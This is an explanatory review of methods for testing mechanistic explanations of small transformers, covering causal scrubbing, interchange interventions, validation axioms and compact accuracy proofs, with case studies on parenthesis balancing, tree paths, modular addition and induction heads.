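Redwood originally hoped for something like a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid, but its researchers came to think this was probably impossible. They regard explanations of networks as defeasible arguments, which can look sound until a further fact overturns them. Rejecting every false explanation would mean ruling out all such facts. They suspected, but did not prove, that this problem is NP-hard, which would mean that an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

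The adversarial scheme had its own unsolved problem. A program that combines the researcher's hypothesis with the opponent's additions must produce a joint hypothesis that preserves all the structure of each. But each side is allowed to redraw the model graph, and the two versions may be impossible to combine. The Alignment Research Center, another AI safety organisation, had worked on essentially this problem without solving it. Forbidding the opponent to redraw the graph would avoid this, but Redwood considered redrawing very important in practice.

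### The worst cases of published circuits

A simpler version of the second opponent needs no joint hypothesis. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits on their worst inputs rather than on average. One completes sentences with the right name in GPT-2 Small, another completes a span of years, and the third predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation, in a four-layer model without MLPs.

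For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 others that supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, they measured the divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
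| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The inputs on which a circuit does worst look ordinary. For "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the full model's top prediction is "Tiffany", while the circuit's is "them". In seven of the ten worst pairs for the Python circuit, the replacements came from the same input, which has a parameter called `file`. In most of these, the circuit's top prediction was `file`, even though that word doesn't appear in the function being documented. Some component outside the circuit evidently affects the answer.

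For the name circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that additional parts of the model become active when the sentence involves something romantic. Six of the ten worst pairs mention a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six use the same sentence about a kiss. The remaining four of the ten, including the worst, mention a basketball. The list alone supports the idea only weakly, though they also offer other evidence.

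The circuit for years held up much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its first choice was the same as the full model's.

The test pairs sentences that are less similar than those in the studies that found these circuits, which arguably makes it too harsh. For the name circuit, the original study gave both sentences in a pair the same object and place. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the published explanation of this circuit doesn't depend on the object or the place, so changing them shouldn't matter. With the original pairing, the averages improved, but the worst case for names was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

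They also calculated that such a test needs 1,049 independent pairs to get an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. The bound is the value at the 99.5th percentile of the sample. This method can't bound the true maximum, because the sample may not include the worst input.

The experiment implements only part of Redwood's proposal. The opponent samples swaps at random and keeps the worst one, and it can't add anything to the hypothesis. The hypotheses also specify only which connections matter, not what each component computes.

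### Many explanations of one network

Even if an account passes every test, another account might pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to let them check an enormous number of candidates. Their main example is a network that computes the XOR of two bits and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

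They searched in two directions. In the first, they ran parts of the network with the rest removed, and found 85 parts, or circuits, that got every answer right. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that every neuron's activity was consistent with its label. Each circuit had 535.8 such labellings on average, for a total of 45,543.

A neuron can have several valid labels because the researcher chooses which activations count as "true". A neuron that outputs how many of its two input bits are 1 is an OR gate if outputs of 1 and 2 both count as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does.

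Méloux and colleagues started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could carry their intermediate values. They accepted a match only if every swap changed the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

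These counts overstate the number of different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so two circuits that differ by a single neuron count separately. Some of the 85 circuits might also fail a resampling test. Removing the rest of the network silences any duplicate of the circuit, but resampling makes the duplicate send signals from an unrelated input, which can make the answer wrong. The 159 matches, however, passed a strict swap-based test, and they include two different algorithms.

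Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Tiny networks trained on one task may have so many explanations because they have a lot of unused capacity. Some evidence supports this, since networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations each, at least up to four gates. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

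Others reply that an explanation needn't be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly treats explanations as useful models for prediction and control. This is reasonable if the rival explanations agree wherever people use them, but they may not. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which also accepts that explanations needn't be unique, measures the practical consequences and reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* raises a related concern about repairing networks. If several features appear to drive the same behaviour and nobody can tell which one does, a researcher can't treat any of them as a faulty part to fix.

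*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations might fit. Sometimes the evidence is too weak to decide between them, and the remedy is to restrict the kinds of explanation allowed. In other cases, the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour, and separating them requires more targeted interventions. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 of the parenthesis classifier might duplicate each other in this way.

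Restrictions on the translation between network and algorithm are particularly important. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), a test based on swaps becomes vacuous if the researcher can use any translation, however complicated. *Parasite Features* describes a definition in which a family of permitted translations is fixed in advance. Redwood's hypotheses about the parenthesis classifier are much less open to this problem because they assign each variable to a whole component or a simple formula, though the freedom to redraw the model graph weakens this protection.

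### Models built from known algorithms

Researchers can measure how well a test catches such mistakes by running it on a transformer designed to use a particular algorithm. Ordinary trained models don't work for this. Tan, Maynard and colleagues note in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) that they know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

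They use InterpBench, a collection of partly artificial models. Some start as programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr turns each program into weights. Compiled weights don't look like those of ordinary networks, so a further step trains a new transformer to do the same computation with more natural weights. When Tan and colleagues applied this training to 30 more models and tasks, only 8 passed their check.

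Language models can now also write such transformers. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent set every weight in code, without training. With the strongest of three language models, all 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting and multiplication, reached 100% accuracy on new examples. The agent mostly implemented textbook algorithms. To check that the networks were understandable, the researchers had the language model describe each one in at most 200 words, then had a fresh session rebuild it from the description alone. The rebuilt networks were also 100% accurate.

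For the parenthesis study, a researcher could build a transformer that performs the count( and horizon tests exactly, then score hypotheses with known mistakes, such as one that replaces count( with equal count or one that omits head 2.1. The results would give her some idea of what a score of 72% or 88% means, provided the artificial model is about as confident in its answers as the trained one. They would still be a rough guide, because networks built from a program probably lack the leftover signals and overlapping roles that made the real classifier hard to explain. The intended program also may not be the only account that fits the finished network.

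## Results on other small transformers

Researchers have applied the same steps, from inspection to a resampling test, to a few other small trained transformers. Their best explanations score between 89% and nearly 100%, but each study measures something different, so the scores can't be used to rank them.

### Finding paths in trees

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer to find paths through binary trees. The prompt lists the edges of a 16-node tree, then gives a goal node and the root. The transformer must output the nodes on the path from the root to the goal, one at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

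The two edges at a fork don't show which branch leads to the goal. Working backwards is easier because every node except the root has exactly one parent. Brinkmann and colleagues concluded from attention patterns, weights and probes that the network starts at the goal and climbs one level per layer.

In a tree with the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5 and 4→6, where the root is 1 and the goal is 6, the first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position for 6 also holds 4. It also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt, where the network makes its prediction. The head in the second layer attends to the edge that ends in 6 and writes 4 at the last position. The head in the third layer uses the 4 to find 2, and the head in the fourth layer uses the 2 to find 1. The last position then holds the path 1, 2, 4, 6, so the next node after the root is 2. Because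 the first layer only prepares this information, five layers remain for climbing the tree from the goal toward the root.

In this account, the head in layer *ℓ* (counting from one) carries a single variable, the node *ℓ* − 1 edges above the goal. The head's output should therefore be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node at that height. In the example, the output of the third layer's head could come from any tree with node 2 two edges above its goal. With these swaps, the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

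This score is scaled so that a uniform guess over all 35 tokens in the vocabulary gets 0% and the original network gets 100%. A uniform guess is a harder baseline to beat than shuffled outputs because it contains no confident mistakes, but the scale is still generous. A uniform guess has a loss of ln 35 ≈ 3.56. A program that knew only the current node's children and picked one at random would have a loss of at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so it would score at least 80% if the original loss is near zero. A program could therefore score 80% without any search, but it would need search to score close to 100%.

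Brinkmann and colleagues describe the swap for one head at a time. If they scored each head separately, their test is less strict than Redwood's, which makes all the permitted swaps at once.

On paths of more than five edges, the account still described the heads in the first four layers well, but swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the network assign high probability to wrong answers. This failure shows that the test can reject the account and that the last two heads do something else on long paths.

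Part of the answer is that the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It uses positions that hold nothing the task needs, such as commas, as working memory. Each of these "register tokens" tends to start from a particular node, before the goal has appeared in the prompt. The last position can then join a stored stretch of path to its own. The other part is a shortcut in the last two layers. For each edge, except those leading out of the current node, attention heads lower the score of the end node and raise the score of the start node. For most nodes the two effects roughly cancel. But the score of a leaf elsewhere in the tree is only lowered, and the score of a child of the current node that has children of its own is only raised. The network is therefore more likely to choose a child that isn't a leaf, which is a sensible guess when the goal is out of reach.

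The evidence for the parts of the account is uneven. The probe scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The first layer joins the two ends of each edge | Probe at the edge's end node | 0.11 before the layer, 1.00 after it |
| Later heads climb one level each | Swaps between trees that share a node | Close to 100% for up to five edges |
| Register tokens hold other stretches of path | Probe | 0.93 |
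| The network uses those stretches | Patching the register tokens | No effect up to four edges, very little at five, a significant effect beyond |
| The network represents the current node's children, and which of them are leaves | Probes after the last layer | 0.98 and 0.96 |

Brinkmann and colleagues also ran a scrubbing test over paths of all lengths and recovered most of the performance. To allow for the shortcut, they did not change anything the last two heads read from the register tokens and the edges' end nodes. The result supports the claim that little else in those layers matters, but the test can't show how the heads use this information.

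The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the network was trained on shuffled lists. The team's preliminary observations suggest that the network handles other orders with similar mechanisms that vary slightly, for example by using different register tokens.

### Modular addition

The best-known algorithm recovered from a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues described it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Grokking means a network fits its training examples early and becomes accurate on new ones only much later. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* documents a rerun that trained a network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network had learned more than 99% of the training pairs by epoch 136, but stayed near chance on the others for thousands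 of epochs.

On inspecting the network, Nanda and colleagues found that it represents numbers by waves of a few particular frequencies. For addition modulo *p*, each frequency has the form *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, where *k* is a whole number. The network uses the Clock algorithm described earlier to get the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) for each frequency. It then gives each candidate answer *c* the score

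$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2.

| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

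The right answer leads by only 0.38 with one frequency but by 1.60 with two, because different wrong answers score highest at each frequency. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a lead of just 0.0015, so the network needs either several frequencies or very large weights.

The original evidence included an ablation in which, according to Redwood Research, setting the key frequencies to zero greatly increased the loss, while setting random other frequencies to zero had no effect. Zero is less arbitrary here than in most networks, because each wave averages zero over all the numbers, but it is still the centre of the circle, where no number lies. The ablation shows which frequencies the network needs but gives little evidence of how it combines them, since a network that ran the Pizza algorithm would also depend on its frequencies.

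Resampling can test the later steps. The task suits it unusually well because exactly 113 input pairs produce each answer, so the researcher can always find another input with the same sum. In the comment mentioned earlier, Chan wrote that the account "held up quite well" under his own version of causal scrubbing. He gave no numbers and didn't describe the hypothesis, so readers can't compare his result with the other scores.

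### The same task, trained again

An account of one network may describe an accident of its training, so Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for what separately trained networks have in common. His method finds a small set of directions along which a layer's activations vary a lot and strongly affect the output. He calls the space these directions span a core if the network still works when he keeps only that space and performs at about chance when he removes it.

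Three one-layer transformers were trained, from different random weights, to predict a sequence that moves at random between four states. The chance of each next state depends only on the present one. The trained weights had almost nothing in common, but each network had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations. The cores pointed in nearly unrelated directions, yet a change of coordinates matched them with correlations near 0.99. The rule that best predicted each core's next position also matched the true transition probabilities.

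Much of this agreement follows from the task. The four states are four points, which span three dimensions if they are in general position. A change of coordinates can map any such set of four points onto any other, so any network that represented the states as points spanning three dimensions would pass the comparison.

Modular addition is more informative because networks can solve it in different ways. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53. In all three, the core's response to adding 1 became a set of rotations at about the time the network started to generalise, but the networks used different frequencies. The claim that the network adds by rotating therefore holds for all three, but any claim about which frequencies it uses has to be checked for each network.

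A single network can also become less dependent on a few key frequencies as it trains. When Schiffman kept training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the networks came close to using all 26 possible frequencies. They still needed about the same number of dimensions to do the task, but he had to remove far more to break them, because the new frequencies duplicated the old ones. Ablating a few key frequencies could thus have a large effect early in training and hardly any later, even though the network still adds by rotation.

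Schiffman's tests keep or remove directions rather than swap activations between matched inputs. His evidence for what a core computes comes from fitting a rule to its activity. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* goes further and argues that such networks converge on the same solution across architectures, random starts and training settings. This appears to conflict with the finding that some networks run the Clock and others the Pizza. Part of the disagreement may be about how much detail two networks must share to count as running the same algorithm.

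### Networks that somebody else chose

In all the cases so far, the researchers picked a task whose solution they knew. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, set two challenges in 2023 to see what happens when they don't know the solution. He trained two small networks on secret rules and asked others to recover each network's rule and mechanism. Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reports that Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges, the second "with some reservations".

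The second network is a one-layer transformer that takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. It is correct for 98.6% of all pairs. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, first tried studying attention patterns, patching, and ablating single neurons, but none of these led to the solution. They then fixed every attention weight at its average, and the network was still correct for 92.7% of pairs.

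The key clue came from a plot of the residual stream just after the attention step, along the two directions in which it varied most. Inputs with answer 1 were already in one corner of the plot. The proposed explanation is that the network adds up a contribution from each number along two directions and answers 1 if both totals pass a threshold. The MLP does little more than combine the two conditions.

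The account permits three kinds of swap. Values along the 126 directions other than the two important ones can come from any input. A value along either important direction can come from any input on the same side of the threshold. If one condition fails, the answer is 0 regardless of the other condition's total, so that total can come from any input.

| Swaps made in the full network | Score |
|---|---|
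| All but three directions | 99.3% |
| All but two directions | 97.1% |
| All but two, plus values on the same side of each threshold | 94.1% |
| All of these, plus free swaps when one condition fails | 94.1% |

The last row supports the claim about how the conditions combine, because the extra swaps did not lower the score. Reducing each total to a yes or no lowered it by three points.

The score is based on answers rather than loss, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn describe it both as agreement with the original network and as accuracy on the true labels. Agreement seems more likely, since one result is above the original network's accuracy of 98.6%. They also don't report the share of pairs with answer 1, so readers can't compare 94% with the score from always guessing the same answer. The test starts halfway through the network, and they relied on plots for the first half, which turns the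 two numbers into totals.

They never found Casper's rule. They argue that the network had stored the answers in compressed form, as a contribution from each number to each total, instead of learning the rule. Casper accepted this as a qualified solution. He took it as a warning against assuming that networks contain tidy programs, and noted that the account doesn't explain why the mistakes cluster near curved boundaries in the pattern of answers. The result also shows that an account can pass a demanding test without describing anything a programmer would write.

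The first challenge used an image classifier, not a transformer, but it shows how setting neurons to zero can mislead. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn proposed that 48 of the network's 200 neurons respond to images resembling a particular handwritten 1, that 31 respond to the inverse of that image, and that 121 do nothing. Setting the 31 neurons to zero made the network put almost every image in the same class. This seemed to contradict their account until they noticed that the group's normal resting contribution is below zero, so zero acted as a strong signal. Resampling within the permitted groups preserved 93–94% of the network's answers. Casper confirmed that they had found the right rule.

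Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers small networks for people to practise on, trained on tasks such as counting the distinct symbols in a list. A new puzzle is due in September 2026.

### Induction heads in a language model

Redwood's second test case used ordinary text and a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Some of the heads are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains the name Kowalski, which the tokenizer splits into "Kow", "als" and "ki". When "Kow" and "als" appear again, an induction head should help the model predict "ki".

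An attention head compares a query from the position that receives information with a key from each position that might supply it, then copies values from the positions that match. In the standard account, a head in layer 0 first copies "als" to the next position, which holds "ki". At the second "als", the induction head's query matches this copy in the key, so the head attends to "ki" and copies it.

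*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* identifies the parts from attention patterns. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 look like induction heads, and head 0.0 mostly attends to the previous token. In the simple account, the query and the value come directly from the token's embedding, the key comes only from what head 0.0 copies from the previous token, and everything else that feeds these parts can come from another text.

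Redwood tested the claims separately and together, and then revised the account.

| Version | What changed | Query | Key | Value | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1 | All layer-0 heads contribute, with attention weights from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2 | Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3 | Four layer-0 heads run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
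| 4 | Version 2, with an approximation of three heads in the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5 | Version 4, with two kinds of position for head 0.0 | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Layer 0 heads often attend partly to the current token, which alters the token's vector in a predictable way before an induction head receives it. The first revision of the account includes this alteration but takes the attention weights from another text, so the weights can't carry information about the present one.

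The second allows for longer matches. If both "Kow" and "als" have appeared before, the case for "ki" is stronger than if only "als" has. The model can detect this only if the queries and keys include earlier tokens.

The third concerns heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which attend to every earlier copy of the current token. The positions of these copies vary from text to text, so attention weights from another text are wrong for these heads. Redwood let them and head 0.0 run normally, and the score rose to 91%. However, the account no longer included any claim about how these heads work.

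The fourth revision restores some of that detail. All copies of a token have the same embedding, so in layer 0 it makes little difference which copy a head attends to. Redwood split the output of each of the three heads into what it would be if the head attended only to the current token, and a remainder. They then took the remainder from another text. The query score barely changed from version 3. The total fell to 86% because the key went back to its form in version 2.

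The fifth adds a rule for when head 0.0 doesn't attend to the previous token as it usually does, for example after an apostrophe or the word "a". The rule treats these exceptions alike even though they differ, but it still gained three points.

In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the other three scores. For the simple account, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 36%. Each error seems to remove a roughly constant fraction of the score that remains after the others, so an account made of three moderately good claims can score poorly overall.

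The 35% is far below the scores for parentheses, but the scale is much stricter. Here 0% means replacing only the induction heads' outputs with those from another text, which raises the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. One percentage point is about 0.0005 of loss, compared with 0.043 for the parenthesis classifier. If 0% instead meant shuffled outputs, and these had a loss of 10, the simple account would score 99.6%.

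The accounts are also less detailed than the ones for parentheses, because they specify which routes carry useful information but mostly not what that information is. This is largely because the inputs are natural text, and a second text with the right repeated tokens in the right places may not exist. Redwood paired each text with a single random one and used the random one only for the parts that are unimportant according to the account.

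The behaviour is also hard to isolate in text. No rule determines when repetition should decide the next word, so Redwood kept only passages ending in tokens after which repetition tends to be informative. Scores were lower when all tokens were included. The heads probably also do things other than induction, which the accounts don't cover. The failures traced to apostrophes and full stops are typical of real text and would never occur in generated strings.

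Alexandre Variengien later ran a similar test on the GPT-2 Small circuit that completes sentences with names. Buck Shlegeris described Redwood's results on that task as mediocre.

### Which cases score well

| Case | What the swaps tested | Meaning of 0% | Best detailed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | Variables at several depths | Shuffled outputs | 72% of loss |
| Paths of up to five edges | The node that each head carries | Uniform guess | Close to 100% of loss |
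| Casper's transformer | Two thresholds, from halfway | No answers preserved | 94% of answers |
| Induction heads | Mostly which routes matter | Induction heads' outputs from other texts | 89% of loss |
| Modular addition | Not described | Not described | No published figure |

The parenthesis task and the tree task both have a known solution and unlimited generated data, so these don't guarantee a high score. The scores seem to differ because of what the heads must carry. In the tree network, each head carries one of 16 nodes and its attention falls almost entirely on one position, so two trees with the same node give nearly the same output. Head 0.0 of the parenthesis classifier carries an average over the whole string, and a small error in the account of that average can cause errors in head 2.1 at any position.

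The tree network also has only one head per layer, so a function can't be split among heads in the same layer. In the language model, the simple account failed largely because several heads in layer 0 contribute to a function that the account attributed to one head or to none.

But the highest scores come from the narrowest tests. The score for trees covers only paths short enough for the proposed method, and the test of Casper's transformer leaves out the first half of the network. The parenthesis account scored 93% when it described only the last step, and its score fell 21 points as Redwood added the earlier steps. Nobody has tested the tree or threshold accounts with an equally deep set of simultaneous swaps, so their higher scores may come partly from easier tests.

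## Other ways to verify a proposed algorithm

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave a network's behaviour unchanged, so it can't test what the network does when one of the algorithm's variables takes a different value. It also tests only a sample of inputs and measures only the final result. Researchers have developed other tests that address these limitations, but most need more information from the researcher, and the strongest guarantees so far apply to tiny or specially modified networks.

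### Changing a variable on purpose

Under causal abstraction, a researcher tests a hypothesis with interchange interventions. She replaces activations in the network with their values from another input, as in resampling, but also makes the corresponding change in the proposed algorithm and checks whether the network and the algorithm then give the same answer.

Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two to get an intermediate value S, then adds the third. For the input [1, 3, 5], S is 4 and the answer is 9. For [4, 5, 6], S is 9. Setting S to 9 while the algorithm processes [1, 3, 5] changes its answer to 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then copies the activation thought to carry S from the network's run on [4, 5, 6] into its run on [1, 3, 5]. If the network also outputs 14, that is evidence for the hypothesis.

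Causal scrubbing would swap this activation only between inputs with the same S. It would instead take the activation from an input like [2, 2, 8], where S is also 4, and check that the answer is still 9.

The extra swaps matter most when some combinations of values never occur in the data. For example, the earlier digit network answers "true" if the first digit or the second is above 3. Suppose the dataset has no inputs where both are, and a false hypothesis is that the network answers "true" if *exactly* one is above 3. On this dataset, the true and false hypotheses permit the same swaps, so both recover 100% of the loss. Scrubbing never gives the output node a "true" from both A and B, because it only reproduces combinations found in the dataset.

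An interchange intervention can create the missing combination. The researcher copies A's activation from the run on (8, 1, 0) into the run on (2, 7, 5), so A and B both indicate "true". If the false hypothesis were correct, the output would change to "false", but it stays "true". This advantage would be smaller for the parenthesis classifier, because random strings include all four combinations of results on the count( and horizon tests.

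The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score below 100%. The score needs a baseline because some interventions leave the algorithm's answer unchanged. If 80% of them do, an accurate network would score 80% even if the researcher swapped a component that does nothing.

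The researcher also has to find the activation that carries each variable. There are far too many possible matches to test them all, so the Stanford team uses probes and attribution to narrow the search. Sometimes several units carry a variable together, as in the hand-built network described earlier. For these cases, *Causal Abstraction* defines distributed interchange interventions, which translate the activations into new coordinates, swap the values there, and translate back. The earlier warning about overly complicated translations applies here too.

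### Where the tests disagree

In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compare these two tests with a third method, called locally consistent abstractions. They show that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. The third method uses an explicit translation from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables and checks one step at a time. Running a step of the network and then translating should give the same value as translating first and then running the matching step of the algorithm.

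| Hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Step-by-step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every variable just stores all its inputs | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Includes only one of two identical mechanisms whose results the network averages | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts |
| Includes invented steps that don't affect the output | Can accept | Can accept | Rejects |

In the first case, the hypothesis permits no swaps, so scrubbing tests nothing. In the second, each step in the hypothesis is correct, but the hypothesis is incomplete. In the third, a test that measures only the output cannot detect the invented steps.

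Scrubbing is stricter than interchange interventions in one respect, because it gives every path its own copy of the input. Head 0.0 of the parenthesis classifier can therefore send head 1.0 a value from one string and head 2.0 a value from another, whereas both receive the same value in an ordinary interchange intervention. But an interchange intervention is much faster, taking little more time than a few normal runs.

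Early versions of the interchange test changed only one variable at a time, which can miss errors when a network has duplicate parts. If the network takes a majority vote among five copies of a computation, changing one copy never changes the answer, so a false account of what each copy does can pass the test. Later versions change several variables at once.

The methods also treat small errors differently. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, using 64-bit numbers, and the hypothesis describes the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the step-by-step check finds only a small error. But over a long simulation the differences grow until the final positions are completely different, and a test on the output rejects the hypothesis. The better method depends on whether the researcher wants to understand the procedure or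 predict the result.

### Checking the internal steps

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out four axioms for checking both internal values and final answers. They divide the network and the algorithm into the same number of consecutive stages. A function α maps the network's activations to the algorithm's values, and a function γ maps such values back to activations. An account satisfies an axiom with error rate ε if the required match fails on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

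| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | After the first *i* stages of each, the values read from the network match the algorithm's |
| Component equivalence | A single stage of the algorithm, given values read from the network, produces the values that the network has after that stage |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing the network's first *i* stages with the algorithm's leaves the final answer unchanged |
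| Component replaceability | Replacing a single stage leaves the final answer unchanged |

The prefix axioms are necessary because errors can build up. If each of ten stages is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole algorithm could be wrong on as many as 50%.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "*x*₀ or *x*₁" and "*x*₁ or not *x*₂", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the transformer was right on 99.76% of new formulas.

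The transformer appears to decide whether a formula is satisfiable by trying the 32 possible assignments of its five variables. Its first layer gathers the two halves of each clause at one position. In the second layer, 34 of the MLP's 512 neurons matter for the answer, and each responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. A high activation in any of these neurons is enough to make the transformer answer "satisfiable".

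The team compared two descriptions of the neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of assignments and activates if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to reduce a neuron's activity.

| Error rate (upper limit at 95% confidence) | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The described neuron activity differs from the network's | 30.9% | 18.2% |
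| The final answer changes when the algorithm replaces everything up to these neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |

A test of the answers alone would favour the simple lists, although they describe the neurons less accurately. The error rates in the first row count a formula as a mismatch if even one of the 34 neurons differs, so the error rates per neuron are lower. If the neurons' errors were independent, they would be about 1.1% for the lists and 0.6% for the trees.

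The results depend partly on the translations. An activation above 0.5 counts as active, but γ sets active neurons to 2. Without this amplification, the replacement changed the answer for up to 13.5% of formulas with the lists and 24.9% with the trees. The team also tested the Clock account of modular addition, which has continuous intermediate values. The account matched perfectly when they treated values as equal if they had the same effect on later stages. When they instead rounded the second stage's values to one decimal place, the error rate was 100%. A researcher therefore has to decide which differences count before saying that an internal step matches.

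### Proving a minimum accuracy

All the tests so far estimate an error rate from samples, so they can miss rare failures. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues use an explanation of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. Inspection suggested that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. When a number increases by one, its attention weight relative to the others grows by a factor of about 3.4. The 41 therefore gets about 53% of the attention in the sequence 40, 40, 40, 41 and about 80% in 39, 39, 39, 41.

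There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so a computer can check them all. This gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, but it soon becomes impractical as sequences get longer. With eight numbers instead of four, there would be about 280 trillion sequences.

A shorter proof uses the account to cover many sequences with one calculation. It gives the parts that the account leaves unexplained the values that would harm the answer most. If the network is still right in this worst case, it must be right for every sequence the case covers. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. A resampling test, by contrast, gives the unexplained parts typical values.

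| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Analyse the network's paths separately, checking sequences of up to three distinct numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use the full account | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Use the full account without the refinement described below | 34.9% | 2 million |

The refinement reduces unnecessary pessimism. Suppose the proof needs the smallest value of *f*(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*) but can't afford to try every combination of *x*, *y* and *z*. Minimising the two terms separately is cheap, but it lets *y* take one value in *f* and another in *g*. If *f* is *y*, *g* is −*y*, and *y* can be 0 or 10, the separate minimums are 0 and −10, although the sum is always 0. The solution is to move the average of *g* over *z*, written $\bar g(y)$, into the first term:

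$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f+g] \;\ge\; \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)+\bar g(y)] + \min_{y,z}\,[g(y,z)-\bar g(y)]$$

In the example, both terms on the right are now 0, which gives the true minimum.

A wrong account can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. A good explanation should give a short proof and a guarantee close to the network's true accuracy. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the method to compare rival accounts of networks that learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Its own account gave tighter guarantees with shorter proofs, and for a substantial fraction of the networks the guarantee was close to the true accuracy.

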